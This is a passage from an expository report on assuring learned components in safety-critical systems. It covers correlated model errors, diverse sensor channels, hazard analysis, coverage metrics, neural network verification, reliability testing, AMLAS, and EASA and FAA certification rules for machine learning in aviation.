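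Goel and colleagues also had models grade each other's answers. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A learned guard could have the same weakness, since it is most likely to approve the errors it would have made itself.

Newer measurements, which include frontier models, look similar to those from the two studies. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote or other method that picks one of the models' answers can be right on those problems.

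Chen first predicted this figure from the pairwise correlations between the models' errors and got only about 2%. So a team that measures the overlap between pairs of channels can still underestimate how often all of them fail. The result rests on 17 problems, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few faulty reference answers would account for part of it. The paper is also a preprint by a single author at a company. Still, the pool contained dozens of models, and a problem counted only if every one of them got it wrong.

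Adding models can reduce accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which one.

A system that can safely decline to answer could make better use of those 15 models. If it answered only when all of them agreed, it would give a wrong answer on at most 1.6% of questions, but it would also decline to answer many questions that the best model gets right. Disagreement between learned channels is therefore more useful for detecting possible errors than for finding the correct answer, if the system has a safe state.

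There is a rough formula for how much extra models add. If n models have errors that all correlate with each other by ρ, they are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. *Hidden Clones* (2026) uses it for models that interpret images and text, where a large family of closely related models may count as little more than one vote. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.65 among 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. By the formula, those 15 models are worth 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand of them would be worth hardly more.

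### What makes two channels different

The easiest changes seem to help least. Nogueira and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. Even using models from different suppliers may help little. On one mixed set of questions, Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

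Sensors that work on different physical principles should do better, because they can make different inputs hard. A camera struggles in darkness, while a lidar supplies its own light. Suppose 1% of scenes are hard for a camera channel and another 1% are hard for a lidar channel, and each channel misses half the hazards in its hard scenes and none elsewhere. What matters is how far the hard scenes overlap:

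| Overlap between the hard scenes | Both channels miss the hazard |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| One-tenth | 0.025% |
| Complete | 0.25% |

One channel misses 0.5%, so two channels that fail independently would both miss 0.0025%. If their misses don't overlap, the pair does better than that. With an overlap of one-tenth, the pair's miss rate is ten times higher than independence predicts, but still 20 times lower than one channel's.

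Different sensors can still feed the same software. In Uber's Tempe car, one tracking program processed the detections from all the sensors, so they all depended on its rules. Two perception networks might also share a list of object classes, a labelling team or a map. If people label the lidar data by looking at the camera images, a pedestrian who is invisible in the images may be unlabelled in both training sets.

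Fixing faults can also make channels more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes individual versions more reliable but may leave them less diverse. A developer who adds every newly discovered hard scene to the training data of both networks faces this trade-off. Adding the scenes is usually still worthwhile because the goal is a safer channel, but the developer then can't assume that an earlier measurement of the overlap between the networks' failures still applies.

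Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, and cite evidence that this holds for perception systems. But they argue that it is hard to show how large the benefit is in a particular design. Some scenes are hard for every system, and they doubt that any test set would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels of a robotaxi, as happened with one of Cruise's cars. They also think such cases don't become noticeably rarer as developers collect more of them.

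They therefore give diverse perception limited credit. They rate a shared local model of the surroundings as "weakly assured" if two systems contribute to it, and give no credit for the diversity if each system builds its own model and nothing compares the two.

A channel without any learning, such as the parcel van's lidar check, has a different advantage. If engineers can assure it by conventional means, the safety argument doesn't need a figure for how often both channels fail together.

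### Testing a camera channel against a radar-lidar channel

A developer could build one complete driving subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar, and have the car brake if either detects a hazard. These subsystems are about as diverse as two learned perception channels can be, and using them seems to greatly reduce the testing needed. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that each subsystem misses fewer than one hazard in 10,000 therefore takes 30,000 encounters with hazards. Showing directly that the pair misses fewer than one in 100 million, the product of those two rates, takes 300 million.

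The developer can do the smaller test and multiply the failure rates only if the radar-lidar subsystem still misses just one in 10,000 of the hazards that the cameras miss. If it misses one in 100 of them, both subsystems fail together once in a million encounters, a hundred times more often than claimed.

The developer can test this assumption by collecting hazards that the cameras missed and checking whether the other subsystem detected them. The table shows how many are needed if it detects them all, and if the cameras miss exactly one hazard in 10,000:

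| Share of camera misses that the other subsystem also misses | Camera misses needed to show it is lower | Encounters needed to collect them | Joint miss rate this supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 3 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 300 million | 1 in 100 million |

Justifying the full product takes as many encounters as testing the pair directly, so the independence argument doesn't reduce the testing needed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion about separately written programs. They found that experiments can't justify assuming independence at very high reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to justify it either.

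The top row is much more encouraging. If the other subsystem detected everything in thirty camera misses, that would support a claim of tenfold improvement over the cameras alone. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think developers can establish modest confidence in independence and detect signs that it is absent.

Even this modest test needs an independent way to find the misses. If the developer finds camera misses by looking for objects that only the radar and lidar detected, the data will omit hazards that both subsystems missed, and the pair will appear to have no shared misses. Knight and Leveson criticised earlier experiments for similarly treating a result as correct whenever two programs agreed. People would have to label the recordings without relying on either subsystem, and they may also find some hazards hard to see.

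The nuclear industry shows how to use diversity without having to quantify it precisely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a power station with a control system, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds while it continues to run, and a shutdown system. The limitation system differs from the control system in function and construction, and almost certainly reduces how often the plant needs an emergency shutdown. But the plant's safety target depends on the shutdown system alone.

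If a car relies on a conventional emergency brake in the same way, the developer would have to test that brake on the hazards that the learned subsystems miss, because those hazards may also be unusually hard for the brake.

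## Which kinds of assurance evidence carry over to a trained model?

A conventional emergency brake is easier to trust than a trained network partly because engineers know how to collect evidence about it. They analyse hazards, trace requirements into the code, check how much of the code their tests exercise, prove some properties, count failures and control changes. The practices that engineers can apply from outside the system mostly work for trained models too, but those that depend on understanding the software mostly don't, and their substitutes are weaker.

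### Hazard analysis

A hazard analysis looks for ways a system could cause harm. In one common method, HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team goes through a design and asks what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that AI may need extra prompts, such as "is a lie" or "is biased". In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) describe a version for perception systems, which adds the errors that bad weather, sensor limits and trained models typically cause.

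System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, starts from who controls what. It can therefore find harms that occur when every part works as specified. For Uber's test car in Tempe, its four steps might look like this:

1. Name the loss to prevent and the hazard that leads to it. The loss is a pedestrian's death, and the hazard is a car that can't stop before it reaches someone in its path.
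2. Draw the control structure. The driving software controls the brakes, the operator supervises the software, and Uber sets the rules for both.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe. Braking is unsafe if it doesn't happen when needed, happens when not needed, comes too early or too late, or ends too soon.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

Under "braking comes too late", the team would find the one-second delay that Uber had added to reduce false alarms. The delay worked exactly as designed. Under "the operator doesn't step in", it would find Uber's decision to remove the second operator. The team could find both without looking inside a neural network, which is why the method transfers so well. (It is also much easier with hindsight.)

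Bloomfield and Rushby cite two analyses by Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA to a learned system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. In both cases they found hazards in the surrounding organisations that nobody had recognised before.

McDermid and colleagues conclude that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes" but that engineers have to supplement them. They think that in a complex environment, engineers can realistically identify hazards only one scenario at a time, and may not know whether they have considered enough scenarios. Some hazards are found only in use. For example, the developers of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer had to revise their analysis after deployment, when they found that the system could correctly detect a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

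### Requirements stop at the data

For ordinary safety-critical software, engineers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They also trace the code back to the requirements, and if some code doesn't come from any requirement, they have to show that it does no harm.

"Detect pedestrians" has no such link to particular weights in a network. The best available substitute traces the requirement to the training data. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, show how with a camera network that detects stop signs. The hazard is a car that drives through a junction because it missed the sign. The example then moves from the hazard to the data in three steps:

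- **Safety requirements for the component.** When a stop sign on the car's route is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in 95% of camera frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. It must report a stop sign that isn't there in less than 1% of frames.
- **Requirements for the model.** The network must score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a standard measure that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed ones. It must reach this score across specified amounts of rain, fog, glare, daylight, damage to the sign and obstruction.
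- **Requirements for the data.** The images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show signs used on British roads, and cover every viable combination of the listed conditions.

Each step can lose something. Suppose the network never detects one stop sign in twenty, perhaps because branches half cover them, and detects the rest in every frame. If engineers pool all the frames, the network can meet the 95% requirement, although the car would drive through one junction in twenty without stopping. The engineers have to count signs as well as frames. Even if the network falsely detected a sign in only 1% of frames, that would mean many false detections an hour, so other software has to wait for several detections before it brakes. Waiting works for random errors but not for an advertisement that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

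Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have to justify these translations, including the choice of 0.90. Experts can review the translations, or engineers can use a simulation to test whether a car stays safe when its network only just meets the requirements. The National Academies committee suggests having several teams write the requirements independently. If the teams largely agree, that is an important sign that the requirements are valid.

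Data requirements don't replace tracing from the software back to its purpose, because no one can go through the weights and remove behaviour that nobody asked for. The committee instead recommends tests that change irrelevant parts of an image, such as the background, to see whether the network's answer changes. It also wants tools that show which parts of an image determined the answer. These tests and tools can reveal an unwanted shortcut, but they can't show that the network has no others.

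### Structural coverage

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to measure how much of the code their tests exercise. They write the tests from the requirements, so if no test reaches a piece of code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. Measuring coverage this way can expose code like Knight Capital's unused Power Peg function.

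The required coverage rises with the danger. For the most critical software, engineers must achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests show that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the water tank's software closes the valve if the level is above 3.5 metres or the float switch is on. Three tests are enough: one with only the level high, one with only the switch on, and one with neither.

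This measurement is almost useless for a neural network. The program multiplies numbers, adds them, often sets negative results to zero, and repeats this for each layer. Processing a single photograph of a half-full tank runs all of this code. A handful of tests can therefore execute every line and show hardly anything about whether the network reads the level correctly, because what the network learned is in the weights.

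*DeepXplore* (2017) proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, the share of artificial neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. This is harder to satisfy, as a standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that recognise handwritten digits.

Researchers have since proposed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced during training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes another, which adapts MC/DC by checking whether a change in one neuron's sign independently changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues built a tool that calculates six such measures and tried it on image classifiers and TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft along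 taxiways (*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, 2022).

These measures are easier to calculate than to interpret. An engineer can read a line of code that no test reached and work out what it is for. A neuron that no test activated usually has no purpose an engineer could look up, so the engineer can't tell from it which test is missing. Meaningless noise may also activate neurons that real photographs don't, which would raise the score without testing the model on anything a camera would capture.

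The evidence that higher coverage means a better network is also weak (*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, 2019). Neuron coverage may still help developers find inputs that a network handles incorrectly, but it shouldn't replace MC/DC in a safety case.

It seems more useful to measure coverage of the operating domain. The stop-sign example has six conditions with three or four values each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. At 100 images per combination, a team would need 172,800 images for one type of sign. It could drop impossible combinations and generate images of some rare ones artificially, as Paterson and colleagues suggest for heavy rain. A gap in this coverage at least has a meaning, such as "no images of damaged signs in fog", but the measure leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list.

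### Formal proof

A proof can cover every input in a range, while a test checks one input at a time. The best-known early proofs about neural networks concerned ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had explored replacing a very large table of advice with 45 small networks, each with 300 hidden neurons and five inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program they used to prove several properties of these networks, including that one of them would always advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left.

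Engineers can specify such properties because each input has a clear meaning, so they can define "near" as a range of distances, but a single pixel of a camera image has no such meaning.

Many verification programs start with a range of inputs and calculate the range of outputs that each layer could produce. If the final range contains no unsafe value, the property holds. Simple versions overestimate the range. Suppose a network computes a = x and b = x, then outputs a − b. The true output is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, a program that treats a and b separately calculates an output range of −1 to 1. Splitting the range of x in half and checking each half reduces this to −0.5 to 0.5.

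Better programs calculate tighter ranges, but they still have to split difficult cases, often by whether a neuron is on or off. Thirty undecided neurons could produce 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion. This is the main reason proof gets so much harder for larger networks.

Researchers have compared these programs in an annual competition since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) and eleven in 2026. The 2026 problems still included ACAS Xu, alongside much larger image classifiers such as VGG-16, a 2014 design with about 138 million weights. But in a typical problem, the program only has to determine whether a classifier's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular image change slightly, and it can run out of time before it does. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026),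 in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

The National Academies committee was harsher in 2025. It described verification methods as "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models and considered it infeasible to scale the methods up to give meaningful safety guarantees for foundation models.

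Programs that verify networks can also be wrong. The competition for these programs gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The 2026 organisers had to write special rules for cases where a tiny difference in the network's output determines whether a property holds. A safety case therefore has to show that the proof applies to the network as it runs on the actual hardware.

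Paterson and colleagues describe a more modest use, in which a program called DeepCert models fog as a gradual change to an image. It can show how much fog the stop-sign network tolerates before its answers become unreliable. The result applies only to the images that engineers checked, and only if real fog resembles the simulated fog. Still, a fog limit is far more useful to a safety engineer than a guarantee about arbitrary changes to pixels.

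### Counting failures

If nobody can prove that a network is safe, the obvious alternative is to test it for a long time. Suppose it runs for n hours without a failure, and an assessor who knows nothing else about it considered every failure rate equally plausible beforehand. Then:

chance of no failure in the next m hours = n / (n + m)

After n hours without failure, a system has a one-half chance of running another n hours without failure, which matches the roughly even odds that Bloomfield and Rushby give. The chance of it running another 10n hours without failure is about 9%. Evidence that a system will run for a billion hours without failure therefore requires about a billion hours of failure-free testing, or 114,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

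Aircraft makers avoid this because they do know something else. They have examined the design, the code and the way the engineers developed it. Suppose this justifies 95% confidence that the software has no relevant faults and will therefore never fail. The remaining 5% covers the possibility that it has faults. If a faulty system would survive n hours with probability x, it would survive n hours and then another 10n with probability x¹¹. After n hours without a failure, the chance of another 10n is:

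(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

Nobody knows x, so conservative Bayesian inference uses the value that gives the worst result. Here that is about 0.78, and the chance is still 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly say that 95% prior confidence makes another 10n failure-free hours likely. The same calculation with other levels of prior confidence gives:

| Confidence beforehand that there are no faults | Worst-case chance of no failure in the next n hours | In the next 10n hours |
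|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 96% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |

Most of the confidence that the system will not fail comes from the prior. Someone who is 95% confident before any test that a system will never fail already gives it at least a 95% chance of running without failure, and the n hours of testing raise this chance only slightly.

The tenfold extrapolation lets a manufacturer proceed in stages, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. If a new fleet will operate for 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to start. The first year's experience then provides evidence for the second year, and so on. The first users take a somewhat greater risk, but the manufacturer has evidence at each stage that the risk is acceptable.

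For a trained model, the prior is hard to justify. The 95% came from examining requirements and code, and engineers can't examine a network's weights in the same way. Developers also often know that the network makes mistakes. If a network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the probability that it never fails is zero.

An assessor can start from a weaker belief, such as the example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) of being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. If that is all the assessor can justify, the least favourable assumption is that the true rate is only just below one in 1,000. No number of successful tests could then support a claim of one in 100,000. The assessor needs some reason to believe in the lower rate before testing begins.

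Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when the results of successive tests are related, good results can eventually reduce an assessor's confidence if the assessor didn't have enough confidence beforehand. This is presumably because a long run of successes may only mean that the tests stayed in easy conditions. They also found that every failure greatly increases the testing needed, which is a problem for components that are expected to fail occasionally.

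### What counts as a test

A failure rate also has to come from a realistic sample. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to verify a network on data with unusually many difficult cases, such as half-hidden signs in fog at night. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the failure rate on such data isn't the failure rate on the road. To estimate that, engineers must either sample normal driving at random or know how often each difficult case occurs.

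Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show how easily operational records can mislead. Their example is a log of 50,000 decisions by a guard that either allows or overrides a car's planned movement, with two false alarms and two missed hazards. At ten decisions a second, the log would cover less than an hour and a half of driving. Many of the decisions would concern the same few vehicles, so they wouldn't be 50,000 independent tests.

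A less detailed log might record four failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed hazards. Salako and Muhammad found that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

It can also be hard to tell whether a decision was a failure. If the guard brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without the braking, and the result depends on their assumptions about the other drivers.

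### Retraining and change control

When engineers change one part of an ordinary program, they work out what else depends on it and retest those parts. This can fail, as it did when Knight Capital moved the counting step that Power Peg relied on. But clear boundaries between parts help engineers limit what they have to retest.

Retraining can change every weight in a network. Suppose the tank's camera network misreads 100 of 10,000 test photographs, but only 80 after its owner retrains it with new images. It may have corrected 50 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. If the new errors all occur when the tank is nearly full, the risk of flooding rises even though the error rate has fallen. The National Academies committee warns that small changes to the data, the model or its surroundings can have very large effects on behaviour.

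After retraining a network, developers may need to collect all its test evidence again. They can easily rerun stored tests, but if they keep adjusting the network until it passes the same tests, those tests become part of its development and are no longer independent. Developers therefore need fresh test data from time to time.

Operating experience is harder to replace. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says test evidence supports a reliability claim only if it comes from the same version of the software. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for 300 hours a month, and their maker retrains the network every month. Each version then collects at most 300,000 hours. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100,000 hours. The National Academies committee wants developers to retrain when they discover unfamiliar situations.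 This should make the network safer, but the hours driven with the old version can't support a reliability claim about the new one.

Salako and Muhammad cite work by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, who use the safe operation of a system's old version to support claims about the new one. Their method requires some reason to believe that the new version is an improvement, and a better average score alone would not justify that belief.

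A network can change when developers install it, even without retraining. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a compact version for a small computer in the car, which stores the weights less precisely. They want engineers to repeat the verification on that computer. With a third-party model, the supplier may make updates that the customer doesn't control. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that the customer can then no longer freeze the version it has assured.

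Basic change control still transfers. A developer can store each version of the weights with its training data and test results, restrict who may install a new version, and go back to an earlier one, as airlines did with the A320's software in 2025.

### Independent teams and incident reports

In conventional safety engineering, the people who verify a system are separate from those who build it. This works for trained models too, but the verification team needs its own data. The National Academies committee wants that team to write its own data requirements and collect its own examples. In the procedure that Paterson and colleagues describe, the developers have a separate dataset for their own tests, and the verification data is withheld from them so that they can't tune the network to it. But both teams may still overlook the same rare situation, just as programmers working separately make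 the same mistakes.

Incident reporting also transfers. Airlines report problems promptly, investigators look for causes rather than culprits, and regulators can order repairs across a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

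Repair is the weak point for a trained model, because retraining may not fix the wider problem and may cause new errors. Engineers also need better records than for most software, including the sensor data and the exact model version. Without these, they may be unable to reproduce the failure.

The practices compare as follows:

| Practice | What it provides for ordinary software | With a trained model | Substitute or addition |
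|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ways the system could cause harm | Largely transfers | Prompts for perception errors, and reviews after deployment |
| Requirements tracing | Links between requirements, code and tests | The links stop at the data | Requirements for the model and its data |
| Structural coverage | Code that the tests missed | Almost worthless | Coverage of operating conditions; neuron coverage is a doubtful measure |
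| Formal proof | Certainty about a property for all inputs in a range | Works for small networks and narrow properties | Limits for specific conditions, such as fog |
| Failure-free testing | A bound on the failure rate, strengthened by confidence in the design | Supports only modest claims | Realistic samples and detailed logs |
| Change control | A limited set of parts to retest | Retraining can affect everything | Stored versions and full retesting |
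| Independent verification | Protection against the developers' blind spots | Transfers | Separately collected data |
| Incident reporting | Faults that tests missed | Transfers, but repairs are less certain | Records of inputs and model versions |

### AMLAS: an argument for the component itself

The stop-sign example comes from AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method developed at the University of York. It combines many of these substitutes into a safety case for the trained component. This makes it the best-developed attempt, among those described here, to justify trust in the component instead of relying entirely on a guard. It has six stages:

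1. Define what the component does, where it will operate and which safety requirements apply to it.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model's performance and robustness.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model with separate data, and with formal proof where possible.
6. Install it, test it in the complete system and monitor it in use.

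At each stage, the team fills in a standard pattern of claims and attaches the evidence for them. This helps reviewers find weak points in the argument. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain. The team removes irrelevant signs and argues that the cameras are comparable. A reviewer could accept both steps and still ask whether British stop signs stand in similar places or whether hedges cover more of them.

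AMLAS also requires the developer to start the safety argument with what the vehicle might do, such as drive through a junction. Reporting only that a network is 99% accurate doesn't show how often the car will do that.

Other teams have used AMLAS for a pedestrian braking system, a wildfire alert system and a system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Paterson and colleagues see these as some evidence that the method is usable, but they don't offer data on whether components with an AMLAS safety case fail less often than others. They designed it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and don't keep learning in use. They also list open questions, including how to define precise safety measures and how to justify the data requirements. These questions affect the main steps of the argument, so a well-organised safety case could still contain a threshold of 0.90 that nobody can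 justify.

The National Academies committee explains why current components fall short even when their average results look good. Suppose a network makes errors in 0.1% of clear scenes and 10% of foggy ones. If 1% of scenes are foggy, its average error rate is about 0.2%. If the same network is used in a region where 20% of scenes are foggy, the average rises to about 2%.

The committee recommends setting a separate accuracy target for each scenario, with stricter targets where errors cause more harm, and engineering the training data to meet them. AMLAS partly does this by requiring the stop-sign network to reach its score across all the listed conditions, so good results in clear weather can't hide bad ones in fog.

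AMLAS doesn't bring the network close to the failure rates that aviation requires. Its example allows the network to miss the sign in one frame out of twenty and relies on the rest of the car to turn many imperfect detections into a safe stop. The final stage of AMLAS also requires the wider system to recover when a deployed model no longer meets its requirements, such as by switching to another component. So AMLAS, the strongest method for assuring the component, still needs a monitor and a fallback.

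## What may learned components do under current standards and rules?

Most current rules limit learned components to jobs where a failure would do little harm or where a conventional safeguard backs them up. Aviation regulators, for example, will consider a neural network that advises pilots, but not yet one whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Few of the documents specifically about learned components are binding law. The rest are voluntary standards, drafts and official advice, although a regulator can give a standard legal weight by accepting it as a way to comply with a binding rule.

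### Aviation starts with the worst failure

Aircraft engineers give each item of software or hardware a development assurance level (DAL), from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how much evidence they need. In March 2024 EASA, the European regulator, published Issue 02 of a concept paper on machine learning, which sets out the levels at which it will initially consider a trained model:

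| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Trained on labelled data | Trained on unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | No | No |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to a few people | No | No |
| C | Major, such as a large loss of safety margin | Yes | No |
| D | Minor, such as slightly more work for the crew | Yes | Yes |

A network that moved an airliner's elevators would normally be at level A. EASA attributes the limits to a lack of operating experience and of accepted ways to meet its hardest objectives at the highest levels. Issue 02 doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning.

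EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside a learned component. In conventional designs, engineers can sometimes assign a lower level to each of two independent parts because both would have to fail. Under Issue 02, a developer can't put two networks in one component and claim the same reduction. This seems right, because different networks often make the same mistakes.

A second scale describes how much authority the system has. At Level 1 it assists a person, who makes the decisions and carries them out. At Level 2 it can act automatically, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, and a person either monitors it remotely or is not involved. Issue 02 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

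A component with little authority can still pose a serious risk. A collision avoidance system may only advise a pilot to climb or turn, but the pilot has seconds to respond, and following the wrong advice could take the aircraft towards the one it needs to avoid.

### Evidence about the learning process

EASA's main addition to conventional practice is learning assurance, the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The trained component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalize to data it hasn't seen, and be robust.

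Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming back up the other. EASA adds a second V for the learning, which makes a W. For a network that recognises runway signs, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers define what the network must do and its operating domain, including the light, weather and types of sign.
2. They collect and check separate datasets for training, validation and testing.
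3. They train the network on the ground and verify the finished model.
4. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion hasn't made it worse.
5. They verify it again on that computer and as part of the complete system.

One objective requires developers to put a number on how well the model will generalise to unseen data. A simple bound shows what this involves. If engineers test a fixed network on n independent images, they can say with 95% confidence that:

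true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(3 / 2n)

With 10,000 images and a measured error rate of 1%, the true rate is at most about 2.2%. Reducing that margin from about 1.2 percentage points to 0.01 would take 150 million images. Tighter formulas require fewer images when errors are rare, but they are still valid only if the test images are representative of what the aircraft will encounter.

EASA acknowledges that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. If developers can't explain a model well enough, EASA expects them to reduce the remaining risk in other ways, such as monitoring the model's output.

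### When engineers know every correct answer

Collision avoidance offers an unusual way round the problem of unseen data. The ACAS X family of systems, which includes ACAS Xu, chooses its advice from a table that engineers calculated in advance. Even a heavily reduced version of the table for horizontal manoeuvres needs more than 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Neural networks need far less space but get some entries wrong.

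Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, correct those entries with a second, much smaller table. They train networks on a simplified horizontal system with about 2.2 million input combinations, then run the networks on every combination and store the correct advice wherever a network is wrong. In flight, the system would look in the small table first and use the network only if it found no entry. In the best designs, the networks alone were right for at least 97% of the entries, and the combined system was right for all of them.

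Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is reasonable here because the aim is to compress a known table, which has no unseen entries. They argue that the complete check satisfies several of EASA's verification objectives by design.

But the guarantee covers only the points in the table. The horizontal system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, or about one every nine degrees, and a real aircraft's bearing will usually fall between two of them. The full systems also have up to 10,000 times as many combinations. Finally, the method needs a table of correct answers, and no such table exists for photographs of pedestrians.

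For other kinds of network, the best evidence covers only levels up to C. Christensen and colleagues cite demonstrations that conventional assurance can work up to that level for some learned components, including a runway sign classifier, but they say the higher levels need new methods.

### What is in force in aviation

Issue 02 is non-binding guidance. For early applications, EASA uses special conditions to turn the document's objectives into requirements for a particular product. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, reported that several manufacturers had applied for approval this way and expected the first approvals by the end of 2025.

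General rules are not yet in place. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07), which it describes as a response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. This proposal covers the general framework, and a second, planned for 2026, would apply it to the rules for each part of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*.

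In June 2026 EASA also released a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper. It adds reinforcement learning, systems that reason from stored knowledge, and Level 3 applications that don't require a person to be present. EASA took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Christensen and colleagues still used Issue 02 as their reference that month because the draft could change.

One idea in the draft would loosen the present limits. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, but never for the most catastrophic failures. There is a good case for this, since a system that prevents many accidents may be worth having even if it occasionally fails. But to show a net benefit, a developer needs to know how many accidents the system causes as well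 as how many it prevents, which is hard to establish for rare accidents.

The industry's own standard, ARP6983/ED-324, is also unfinished. It would cover the development of learned aviation systems much as DO-178C does for conventional software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has worked on it for several years. EUROCAE put a draft out for comment in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025)), and the committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) still listed the standard as in development, with a target of December.

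The first version will cover only levels C and D. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not agree on initial guidance for A or B.

### The FAA starts with single projects

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is moving more gradually. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety sets out a strategy without detailed certification rules. The FAA wants to start with narrow functions at low criticality, use existing procedures where they work, and settle new questions with each applicant in a document called an issue paper.

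Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, tried this with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved a method for showing that such a network complies with the rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues consider this proof that existing processes can certify new learned systems. (Cofer works for Collins.) The approval is encouraging for advisory functions, but it is little evidence about networks that control the aircraft.

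The FAA has also criticised the draft ARP6983/ED-324 for concentrating on how developers build a model rather than on the finished model. It wants developers to set requirements for the model's precision, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, and for how well its data cover the valid inputs. They would then have to show that the installed system meets these requirements.

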